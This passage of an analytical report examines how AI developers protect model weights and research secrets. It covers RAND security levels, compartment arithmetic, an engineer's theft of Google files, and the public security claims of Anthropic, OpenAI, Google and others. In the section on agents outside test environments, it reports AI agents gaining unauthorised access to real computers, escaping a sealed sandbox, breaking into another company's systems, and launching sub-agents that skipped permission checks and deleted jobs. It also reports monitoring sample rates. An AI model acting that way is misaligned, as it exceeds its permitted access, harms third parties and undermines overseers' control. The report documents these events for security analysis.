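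These ratings are weaker evidence than they appear. The experts gave yes-or-no answers about whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5. A high score means that most experts thought the attack was feasible, not that it would usually succeed. If 14 of 20 experts said yes, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, even if RAND had picked them at random from everyone qualified.

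It did not pick them at random. Three of the 20 specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research. People from intelligence agencies mostly considered shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the rooms were worth the money. A different group might have produced a different ranking.

The ratings are useful for finding threats that a developer has overlooked, and the agreement about basic precautions is reassuring. But the ratings don't measure how often each attack happens or how much each precaution reduces the risk, and a developer needs both to set a budget. A developer could learn more by hiring testers to approach its staff at conferences and counting how many employees reveal confidential information.

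### A researcher's working day

The five insight security levels are cumulative, and each also includes RAND's measures for protecting model weights at the same level. The table describes how a researcher's working life changes at each level.

| Level | What the researcher notices | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | A second step when logging in, and software on the laptop that looks for intruders | Minimal |
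| ISL2 | Sensitive work discussed only with teams that need it, a company-managed phone, a formal exit procedure on leaving | Minimal |
| ISL3 | A separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, no personal devices or memory sticks, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Soundproof, radio-shielded rooms without wireless internet, a second person present for the most sensitive material, rules on foreign travel and publications | Reshapes how the company works |
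| ISL5 | Work only at approved sites, perhaps with living quarters there, a security clearance, membership of only one top compartment | More severe still |

The ISL2 measures are cheap, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already have them. One AI-specific measure is to control which secrets go into training data, because a model trained on internal documents might repeat them to a customer.

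Productivity losses begin at ISL3, which turns need-to-know sharing from a habit into a formal system. Each compartment has a code word and a list of members, and the company's login system keeps everyone else out. A researcher who is stuck on a problem may no longer be able to ask the colleague who has solved it, or even find out that a solution exists. Software also restricts screenshots and copying, and flags unusual behaviour, such as an employee suddenly downloading hundreds of documents. ISL3 is demanding, but many defence contractors already work under similar rules.

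At ISL4, the rules extend into private life. Researchers must report certain relationships, get approval for social media posts, and work remotely only from fixed locations that the company has approved. They must also take holidays, so that whoever covers for them has a chance to notice anything odd. The company may also set canary traps, giving each person a slightly different version of a document so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source.

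ISL4 also bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. A frontier developer can run its own model instead, but an assistant that can read all the company's code might reveal one compartment's secrets to a researcher in another. To prevent this, the developer would need to restrict what the assistant can read based on who is using it, which would make the assistant less useful.

A company can build shielded rooms and restrict travel by itself, but RAND expects it to need government help with some measures at the top two levels. Vetting is the clearest example, because only a government can grant a security clearance or check a candidate against intelligence files. RAND also says the isolated facilities at ISL5 may need official coordination and take years to build and accredit. *Situational Awareness* adds that governments can threaten leakers with prison.

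The experts largely agreed that strong protection is costly and that determined states are hard to stop without it, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justifies the cost for a particular company. RAND's framework cannot settle this because it leaves each developer to judge what its secrets are worth.

### What a compartment buys

Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and 20 valuable secrets, and each researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking everything they know. The table compares a company in which everyone knows every secret with one that divides its researchers into 20 compartments of 50. The figures are invented to illustrate the benefits and limits of compartments.

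| | No compartments | 20 compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one leak in a year | 63 percent | 63 percent |
| Average number of secrets lost in a year | 12.6 | 1.0 |
| Pairs of researchers who can discuss their secrets freely | 499,500 | 24,500 |

Compartments reduce how much each leak reveals, but the chance of a leak stays the same because they don't make anyone more trustworthy. They are also RAND's main defence against planted recruits at ISL4, where such people remain hard to detect.

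Dividing people into these compartments would cut the number of pairs who can talk freely by 95 percent. Research would slow by much less, because most of those pairs would never have had a useful conversation and the people most likely to help each other would usually share a compartment. But some of the lost conversations would have been valuable, and nobody can know in advance which ones.

The arrangement is also oversimplified, because somebody has to combine the 20 methods into one model. For ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest combining the secret components only when a computing job needs them. For ISL5, they suggest barring anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, though they admit that this is especially difficult in AI research. The few people who plan a whole training run would still need a broad view of it, which makes them the most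 attractive targets for spies.

Secrets also leak from small compartments when people change jobs. If 10 percent of the people who know a secret move to a competitor each year, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one person from a group of 50 will have moved within six months. For a group of 24, the chance is 72 percent after six months and 99 percent after two years. Many of these people will keep their promises of secrecy. But a compartment seems better at delaying a leak than at preventing one, which may be enough for a secret that stays valuable for only six months.

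### Known and alleged losses

Few thefts of AI know-how are publicly known. In 2023, an intruder compromised OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. The opinion article mentions the breach only briefly and doesn't say how much the intruder learned or whether anyone used it. Researchers explain their ideas to each other in plain language on such systems, so an intruder can learn a method there without touching the code or the weights. Separate channels for each compartment would limit how much one break-in could reveal.

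The best-documented case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The indictment put the total at more than 1,000 files. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that lets chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom networking card, according to EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal*. The chip designs fall outside a strict definition of algorithmic secrets, but much of the rest resembles the training pipeline in the table.

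While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that one of his company's documents mentioned his experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google identity card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

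None of this took much technical skill. The judge found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Both descriptions fit someone who repeated a simple act for a year. The case supports the RAND experts' view that insiders are a serious threat, and ISL3's staff monitoring and limits on copying are supposed to catch this kind of theft.

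A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Prosecutors had asked for 70 months (Soha, *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*).

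Lawsuits between developers have achieved less. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that eight former employees took source code and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI. A judge dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI file a revised complaint, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. She dismissed the revised complaint on 15 June and barred xAI from refiling it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*.

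The judge ruled that xAI had failed to show any wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, not that the employees had taken nothing. xAI has also sued one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, who denies wrongdoing.

These cases probably give a distorted picture of how secrets leak. Both court cases involve copied files, which leave evidence. Lawsuits rarely follow when someone passes on a secret in conversation or steals it carefully enough to avoid discovery.

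### What a court can recover

Under American trade-secret law, a company can ask a court to order the return of stolen documents, forbid their use and award damages. It must first show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret. The access lists and confidentiality agreements at ISL2 and ISL3 therefore help a company's legal case as well as its security. The law does not stop a rival from using a method that it discovered independently or worked out from the finished product.

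Court cases also tend to end long after the secret has lost its value. Ding was sentenced more than four years after his first upload, whereas a method may stay valuable for only six months or two years. Civil courts can issue emergency orders much sooner, but only if the owner discovers the theft in time. Ding's restitution was less than a thousandth of the $333 million that a valuable method might save a thief on one large training run, although restitution need not reflect the full value of what was stolen.

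Economic espionage carries a maximum sentence of 15 years per count, compared with 10 for trade-secret theft, but it is harder to prove. Prosecutors must show that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge found too little evidence of this for the months when Ding was copying files. Mint reports that Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme only in late 2023, after the last upload. Someone who steals first and looks for a government sponsor later may therefore escape the more serious charge.

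Suing the thief's new employer is difficult too. In the xAI case, the court held that asking a job candidate about past work does not amount to inducing them to reveal secrets, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. Experts could compare the two companies' code if the new employer had copied a training pipeline, but if it had only adopted a tuning trick, its managers might honestly believe that their new recruit had just thought of it. The law therefore helps least with compact secrets, which are also the hardest to protect from theft.

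Employment contracts have similar limits. A confidentiality agreement still applies after someone leaves, but the company has to prove that they broke it. Non-compete agreements would avoid that problem by barring former staff from working for a rival, but courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, generally refuse to enforce them.

This weakens the comparison with trading firms in *Situational Awareness*, because many of those firms use non-compete agreements to keep departing staff out of the industry until their knowledge is out of date. Developers in California have to rely more on incentives to stay, such as shares that staff forfeit if they leave early.

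### Secrets or weights first?

Brundage would concentrate on protecting weights. He argues that a secret that fits in a sentence or two is hard to protect, and that methods matter only because they help people make better weights or use them more effectively. He says most computing hardware runs finished models, so who has the most capable weights is what matters in the end. He accepts that some secrets deserve protection for a time, but would not base a large joint effort between companies and governments on them.

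His point about hardware may be right for the world as a whole, but Epoch AI found that developers use most of their computing power for experiments. A stolen method can make a rival's experiments far more productive.

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that algorithmic secrets were "arguably even more important right now" than model weights. He argued that a stolen copy of GPT-4 would soon be out of date, while the methods then under development would shape the models of the following years. He estimated that American developers' secrets could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power, if the developers kept them.

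That estimate depends on how long secrets last. Aschenbrenner assumed that better methods make computing about three times as productive each year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage requires a lead in methods of about two years, and a hundredfold advantage requires about four. A six-month lead gives only a 1.7-fold advantage. His best reply is that some breakthroughs do more than save computing power. If rivals cannot make progress at all without a certain idea, extra chips won't replace it.

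He also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and that without leaks a few American developers would pull far ahead. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only about four months behind in early 2026, but the small gap does not show how much theft contributed. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, said he assumed China was downloading all of the American labs' research every night.

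Others doubt that secrecy is desirable. Aschenbrenner himself recounts that the physicist Niels Bohr opposed secrecy in nuclear research on principle, though other physicists eventually imposed it for fear of a German bomb. AI developers have benefited greatly from published methods such as the transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose five developers each discover two useful methods a year. Each can use all ten if everyone publishes, but only its own two, plus any it rediscovers, if everyone keeps their secrets perfectly. Secrecy between American companies therefore slows American research as well, although publication would also give foreign rivals all ten methods.

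Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods developers should publish. They point out that a technique for better medical reasoning has very different consequences from one that makes weapons easier to build. They also suggest paying particular attention to cheap methods for improving a finished model, because a small group could apply them to a model that anyone can download.

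Brundage has the better argument, which is to spend first on protecting weights. Stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so protecting the weights also protects some secrets, with less disruption to research. A developer can similarly protect secrets that exist mainly as files, such as its training code and records of failed experiments.

Strict compartments make the most sense for the few ideas that a small group can use, that the product does not reveal, and that rivals are unlikely to find soon. A tuning trick might qualify for a while, as long as only a few researchers needed it. The idea of a reasoning model would have stopped qualifying once OpenAI released one.

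## How well the leading developers protect themselves now

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. That level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a foreign intelligence agency that counts the company among its ordinary targets. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

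Press accounts of the story do not identify the assessors or explain their method. "Just below SL3" could describe a company that lacks five of RAND's 262 controls, or one that has all of them on paper but would still fail under attack. A rating based on a serious attempt to steal the weights would be far more informative than one based on a checklist. According to newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek account of the story, the ratings describe resistance to attack and do not mean that anyone has stolen a model.

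One named expert, Brianna Rosen, supported the ratings. She is research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and a former White House National Security Council official, and she has studied both companies' security. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She thinks stopping a state such as China would require isolated networks, tighter control of suppliers and fewer staff with access, which could slow the companies' research. Her statement makes the story more credible, but she may have relied on the same assessments as the unnamed sources.

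Neither company disputed the rating in the press accounts. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights. It also said that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with government, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). This reply comes close to agreeing with the rating. OpenAI called the security of its models a top priority and pointed to several layers of defence, some of which use AI. That description would fit almost any level, because even a company at SL2 has several layers.

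A state still has a financial motive to steal from a developer at SL3, because even a small chance of success would justify the cost of a standard state operation. This doesn't prove that the companies should already have paid for SL4, since nobody has published what it would cost them.

### Anthropic's standard and its exceptions

Anthropic activated its main set of protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, distinct from RAND's similarly named SL3, and it covers misuse by customers as well as theft.

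Eight days before that release, on 14 May, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that ASL-3 no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, defines these as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Because the definition depends on access, even an unskilled insider can count as sophisticated. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in 2025 that outsiders did not know what share of the staff had such access. He argued that if the share was large, the change could greatly reduce security.

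A developer could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3, because RAND's third class of attacker includes employees with legitimate access. This gap would remain even if, as Anthropic could reply, some people need this access for their work and no affordable standard stops every trusted employee. Anthropic also relaxed the ASL-3 standard just before having to meet it, which weakens the standard as a promise.

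The February 2026 report lists other attackers outside the scope of ASL-3. They include state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to build new attacks from previously unknown flaws. Anthropic wrote that defending against the excluded attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

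Anthropic changed the policy again that month. Earlier versions had listed specific required controls, which Anthropic now called overly rigid. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, relies instead on a roadmap of planned improvements and on regular risk reports. It also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the industry recommendations name RAND's SL4 and call for protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

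Anthropic has not promised to reach SL4 unilaterally. Thezvi objects that Anthropic presents the recommendations as what would keep the world safe, so by its own account anything less is not enough. He also points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

There is a reasonable case for both decisions. A company that moved to SL4 alone would face costs and delays that its rivals avoided. A fixed list of controls also goes out of date as attackers improve. But outsiders can check a list item by item, whereas they have to take the company's word that it has met a general aim.

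### What Anthropic says it does

The February report describes ten notable controls for protecting weights. The table groups them and shows what an outsider would still need to know to judge their strength.

| Stated control | Missing detail |
|---|---|
| Limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems | The limit itself |
| Approval by a second employee before anyone gets access to weights | How many people can approve, and whether anyone can override the rule |
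| Only approved software on employees' devices | Whether a similar rule covers the servers that hold the weights |
| Physical security keys, company-managed devices and hourly logins for privileged accounts | How many people and programs have such accounts |
| Separate networks, limits on where weights may be stored, and rejection of requests from unapproved locations | How many copies of the weights exist, and where |
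| Central monitoring for unusual activity | How quickly it has detected testers posing as thieves |

A theft could take hours or years depending on the first missing number, the limit on outgoing data. Anthropic could truthfully claim to limit outgoing data in either case.

In 2024, RAND named seven measures that developers should prioritise. It said that none was widely implemented but all were feasible within a year. Anthropic's list covers several, including layered defences and control over where the weights are kept. The list does not mention outside red-teaming, an insider-threat programme or confidential computing. Anthropic may have all three, since it chose to describe only its notable controls, but outsiders cannot infer this from the list.

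The report also shows that customers could use Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, through Anthropic's own service and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Several companies' data centres therefore probably hold copies of the weights, and a thief would need to steal only one copy.

Anthropic also offers a government version of Claude on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, to users with security clearances working on accredited networks. A developer can therefore sell a model on a closed network if its customers are willing to work there. But the most capable government version at the time was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold to the general public, so a thief could target less protected copies of that model.

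### Emergency work in 2026

Anthropic's largest known security effort began in early April 2026. The company had just developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, and concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". It redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers also moved from training models, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

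Anthropic says it reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify one another's identity, and retired old infrastructure. These are sensible, standard measures. Anthropic still had this work to do in spring 2026, which suggests that the ten controls in the February report left significant gaps.

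The effort is also rare public evidence of what a developer will give up for security without being legally ordered to. If each of the 150 engineers cost $500,000 a year and stayed for three months, their time cost about $19 million, or roughly 0.1 percent of three months' revenue at the August rate of $65 billion a year. Forgoing their usual product work probably cost more, but Anthropic has published no estimate. Some of the effort also went to reliability and privacy rather than preventing theft.

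### What the August report concedes

Sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of attack remain outside the scope of ASL-3. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the successor to the February document, adds that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can stop these attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's account on ai.rud.is.

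Anthropic's admission about its own security is credible, because a company gains little by advertising a weakness. Its claim about its rivals deserves more caution, because Anthropic cannot inspect their defences and its own shortcomings look more acceptable if everyone shares them.

Anthropic gives three reasons why the problem is likely to get worse:

- It keeps adding computers from suppliers whose security varies in quality, which gives attackers more places to try.
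- AI improves attackers' abilities faster than defences mature.
- Stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make the legitimate service less useful to a would-be copier, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

A developer that keeps its security budget constant would therefore become less secure relative to the attackers it faces. Anthropic says it is investing in stronger safeguards, but it gives no date by which they will be able to stop an attack by a state.

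The blogger also reports that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. In February, the public version of the list showed only one redaction, on the rule that a second employee must approve access. The increase could mean that Anthropic had found more weaknesses, or that it had described them more frankly in the internal version.

According to the report, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations because of its cyber abilities, and sells a version called Fable 5 to the public. The two have identical weights, but Fable 5 has more extensive classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. A thief who copied the weights from a server running Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5. Limiting who may use Mythos 5 reduces misuse through the official service, but it doesn't reduce the number of places from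 which someone could steal the model.

### Contractors who found a way in

In April 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights or reached customer data.

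Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. But its own monitoring had missed the misuse. It learned of the problem from an outside tip, after the contractors had been able to access Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

An API key gives no direct access to the weights, so they did not come close to being stolen. But a two-week delay would be dangerous on a system that held the weights, because a thief with a fast enough connection could copy a whole model in that time.

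The same platforms had a longer-lasting fault. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting switched off the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and the logs that would have recorded flagged requests. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors rather than Anthropic, had access during that time. A later search of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed without its knowledge. This fault affected safeguards against misuse, but controls on the weights could also fail unnoticed.

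### OpenAI

OpenAI said in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that several people had to approve access to stored research weights, and that its research systems could connect only to approved internet addresses. If this was accurate, OpenAI was blocking outgoing connections by default about two years before Anthropic reported doing so on its own clusters.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had sped up a security clampdown after DeepSeek released a competing model that January. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. According to the report, OpenAI compartmentalized work in what staff called "tents". During the development of o1, its first reasoning model, employees could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who were in the same tent. The company also kept some technology on computers with no outside connection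 and scanned fingerprints at the doors to certain rooms.

These measures address different risks. Tenting limits what one talkative or dishonest employee can reveal, which was a weakness in 2023, when an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. A fingerprint scanner stops a stranger with a borrowed identity card, but not an authorised employee who intends to steal. The newspaper's account is evidence that OpenAI introduced the measures, but not that they worked. The December 2026 ratings suggest that together they provided no more than SL3 security.

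OpenAI's formal commitments are in its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels. For a model at the High level, it requires security controls such as layered defences, tight access management and independent audits. It does not commit OpenAI to a RAND security level or limit the number of people with access. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI said it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

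That second promise became important in 2026. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on its Astra model wherever the work did not meet strengthened controls. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training programme for two weeks. In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and began releasing it two days later with limits on its cyber abilities.

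The pauses show that OpenAI was willing to lose time to fix its controls. They are weaker evidence of how well it protects its weights, because the immediate problem was what the agents might do to other people's computers. To judge that protection, an outsider would need to know what the security standard for a Critical model requires and whether an independent party has tested it against a state-level attack.

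OpenAI and Anthropic received about the same rating in December, although Anthropic has published much more about its weaknesses. Publishing more weaknesses is therefore weak evidence that a developer is less secure than one that discloses less.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the clearest of the three about which RAND level should apply to which model. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for a model that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or with weapons capable of causing mass casualties. The recommendation rises to SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, and to SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of a research team.

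This approach saves money on less dangerous models and gives the most protection to those whose theft could most help a rival catch up. But SL2 seems low for a model that helps with mass-casualty weapons. SL2 should stop a lone professional, but not a criminal group with a hundred times the budget. Google's choice makes sense only if such a group would gain little from the theft, for example because a similar model was freely available.

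The levels do not bind Google, which describes them as recommendations for the industry because society gains little if one company protects a dangerous ability and another with the same ability does not. Google says its own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protections. Anthropic makes much the same argument about SL4. Each company can then wait for the others, which is the tragedy of the commons that Aschenbrenner described.

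Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so it depends less on outside suppliers than OpenAI or Anthropic does. It has also defended itself against state hackers for many years. Its framework does not capture these advantages. Even so, Linwei Ding copied confidential files from its systems for almost a year. The December 2026 report covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google has not published a RAND rating for itself.

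### Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers

At least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). These frameworks describe measures developers intend to take, so the increase does not show that security has improved as much.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) says that Meta would stop developing a model that reached the framework's critical level of risk. A small number of experts would keep access, with protection against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The phrase "commercially practicable" lets Meta decide how much protection is too expensive. Meta long published the weights of its main models, so it had little need to protect them after release. It has a greater need now that it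 also keeps some models closed.

xAI made a bolder claim in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, saying that its security could already prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. That would be close to SL3, but the framework gives almost no supporting evidence. A month earlier, the security journalist Brian Krebs had reported that a US government employee accidentally published a key that gave access to more than 50 of xAI's models. As in the case of Anthropic's contractors, this access let people use the models but not copy their weights. The leak still shows a lapse in handling keys, which is a basic part of the security xAI claims to have.

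The leading Chinese developers have fewer secret weights to protect, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have published the weights of many of their best models. They still have to protect unreleased models, unpublished methods and customer data, and they disclose very little about how they do it. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet with no password. It contained chat histories and secret keys, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. This one incident is weak evidence of how secure DeepSeek is now, or of how secure Chinese developers are in general.

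### Agents outside their test environments

Several developers had a different kind of security failure in the summer of 2026, when AI agents got out of the sandboxes where the developers were testing them. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as write text. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that is meant to keep those actions from affecting real systems.

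The failures at Anthropic and OpenAI had different causes. In July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests. The models could reach those computers because an outside partner had left the internet connection open by mistake. At OpenAI, models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape from a sealed sandbox.

These sandbox escapes did not give anyone else a copy of the models. The model runs on a separate server, and the sandbox holds only the programs and files it is working with. An agent that reaches the internet from the sandbox can attack other computers, but its terabyte of weights stays on the developer's systems.

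Developers have reason to be less confident in isolation as a defence. A developer that limits what researchers can take from a server also relies on barriers between networks, correct settings and software without serious flaws. Anthropic admitted that in its test environments it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. For weights, even SL3 requires more than one independent layer. A physical limit on a cable's capacity would still hold if a sandbox failed, which is an argument for investing in such limits.

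Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It has also moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger sandboxes, and it asks outside testers to check that each environment is sealed before they start. When it searched recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach a forbidden outside system. It did find that models had exploited faulty settings, but none of these cases compromised an outside system.

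Agents also create a new insider problem, since they often work with an employee's permissions. In one case in the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Automatic monitoring covered neither the employee nor the agents. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs had disappeared, and quiet copying would have left a less obvious trace. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

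Even existing monitoring examines only a sample. Ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's later checks covered 25 percent of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which models used tools. If an agent took ten harmful actions and the monitor flagged every one it checked, the chance of catching at least one would be 94 percent at the higher rate and 2 percent at the lower. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its best agents.

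US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. A follow-up letter from his office lists this among the questions the company had not fully answered. The answer would show whether such a model, once past one barrier, would then reach the weights or face several more barriers.

### Why so few details are public

Critics argue that the companies' plans lack the detail needed to be credible. Arnold (2025) wrote in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that leading developers were "still operating like commercial tech companies" while building systems of national importance. He argued that more transparency would not fix this, because secure data centres and supply chains take years to build. Thezvi argues that the main weakness of Anthropic's policy is that readers must trust a company that can rewrite its own commitments.

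The companies have good reasons to withhold some information. A list of unmonitored systems, for example, would be useful to a thief, so Anthropic can't be expected to publish one. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, says the company removes text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Anthropic shows the removed text to an internal review team and some outside reviewers, and asks them whether each removal was justified.

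But the risk of helping attackers justifies withholding only some of the missing information. RAND has published hundreds of recommended controls, and saying that a company has adopted most of them would tell an attacker little. The date of the last outside test, or the share of staff with access to weights, would also reveal much less than a network map. Such details could embarrass the company, and outsiders can't tell whether it withholds them for that reason or for security.

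Outside review has so far done little to settle the matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), conducted for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed one part of the August report. It examined the models' behaviour, not the protection of weights. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to block or redact their review. They say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of the whole report but had not done so.

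Thezvi nevertheless thought better of Anthropic after reading the August report, because the company had disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld. That seems fair, because if critics treat each admission as proof of negligence, developers will admit less, and xAI's unsupported claim will look better than Anthropic's detailed disclosure.

The table sets each developer's claims beside the outside evidence. The dates show how old some of that evidence is.

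| Developer | Stated target | Claimed status | Outside evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3, which excludes states and insiders with access to weight systems; SL4 recommended for the industry | ASL-3 in force; cannot yet stop the excluded attackers | Rating at or just below SL3 from two unnamed people; contractors' unauthorised use of Mythos Preview | Claim August 2026; rating December 2026 |
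| OpenAI | Security controls for High and Critical models, with no RAND level | Multiple layers of protection | Same rating from the same two people; agents' escape from a sealed sandbox | Claim and rating December 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities; recommended, not binding | No published RAND level | Ding's copying of confidential files | Framework September 2025; copying 2022–23 |
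| Meta | Protection of critical-risk models where feasible and commercially practicable | No published RAND level | No public assessment known | Framework February 2025 |
| xAI | Protection against motivated non-state thieves | Says it already has this | Accidental publication of a key to more than 50 models | Claim August 2025; key July 2025 |
| Leading Chinese developers | No RAND target known | Little disclosed; many of their best models have public weights | DeepSeek's open database | January 2025 |

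## Secret programmes whose security costs were hidden

Like AI developers today, American military programmes have guarded valuable secrets since the Second World War without a public account of the cost. Historians have had decades to find out what the spending achieved.

An organisation can conceal its security spending from the public and the legislature. It can also record security costs under other headings, such as construction, salaries or software, so that nobody can total them even with full access to the accounts. AI developers probably do both. The product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security work in 2026, for example, presumably stayed on the payroll as product engineers.

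| Case | Known security spending | Who paid | Who could check | Did the secrets hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | No separate figure; about $2 billion for the whole project | Taxpayers, through funds that most of Congress did not understand | The president, a few officials and a handful of legislators | Against Germany and Japan, but not the Soviet Union |
| US classified information, 2017 | About $19.9 billion, from estimates that nobody could audit | Taxpayers, partly through contractors' prices | An oversight office that could not verify the figures | No overall measure exists |
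| F-35 fighter | No separate figure | The governments that bought the aircraft | Those governments and the main contractors | No |
| Google after its 2010 intrusion | Unpublished | Google | Google | Not against an employee in 2022–23 |

### Money that Congress could not see

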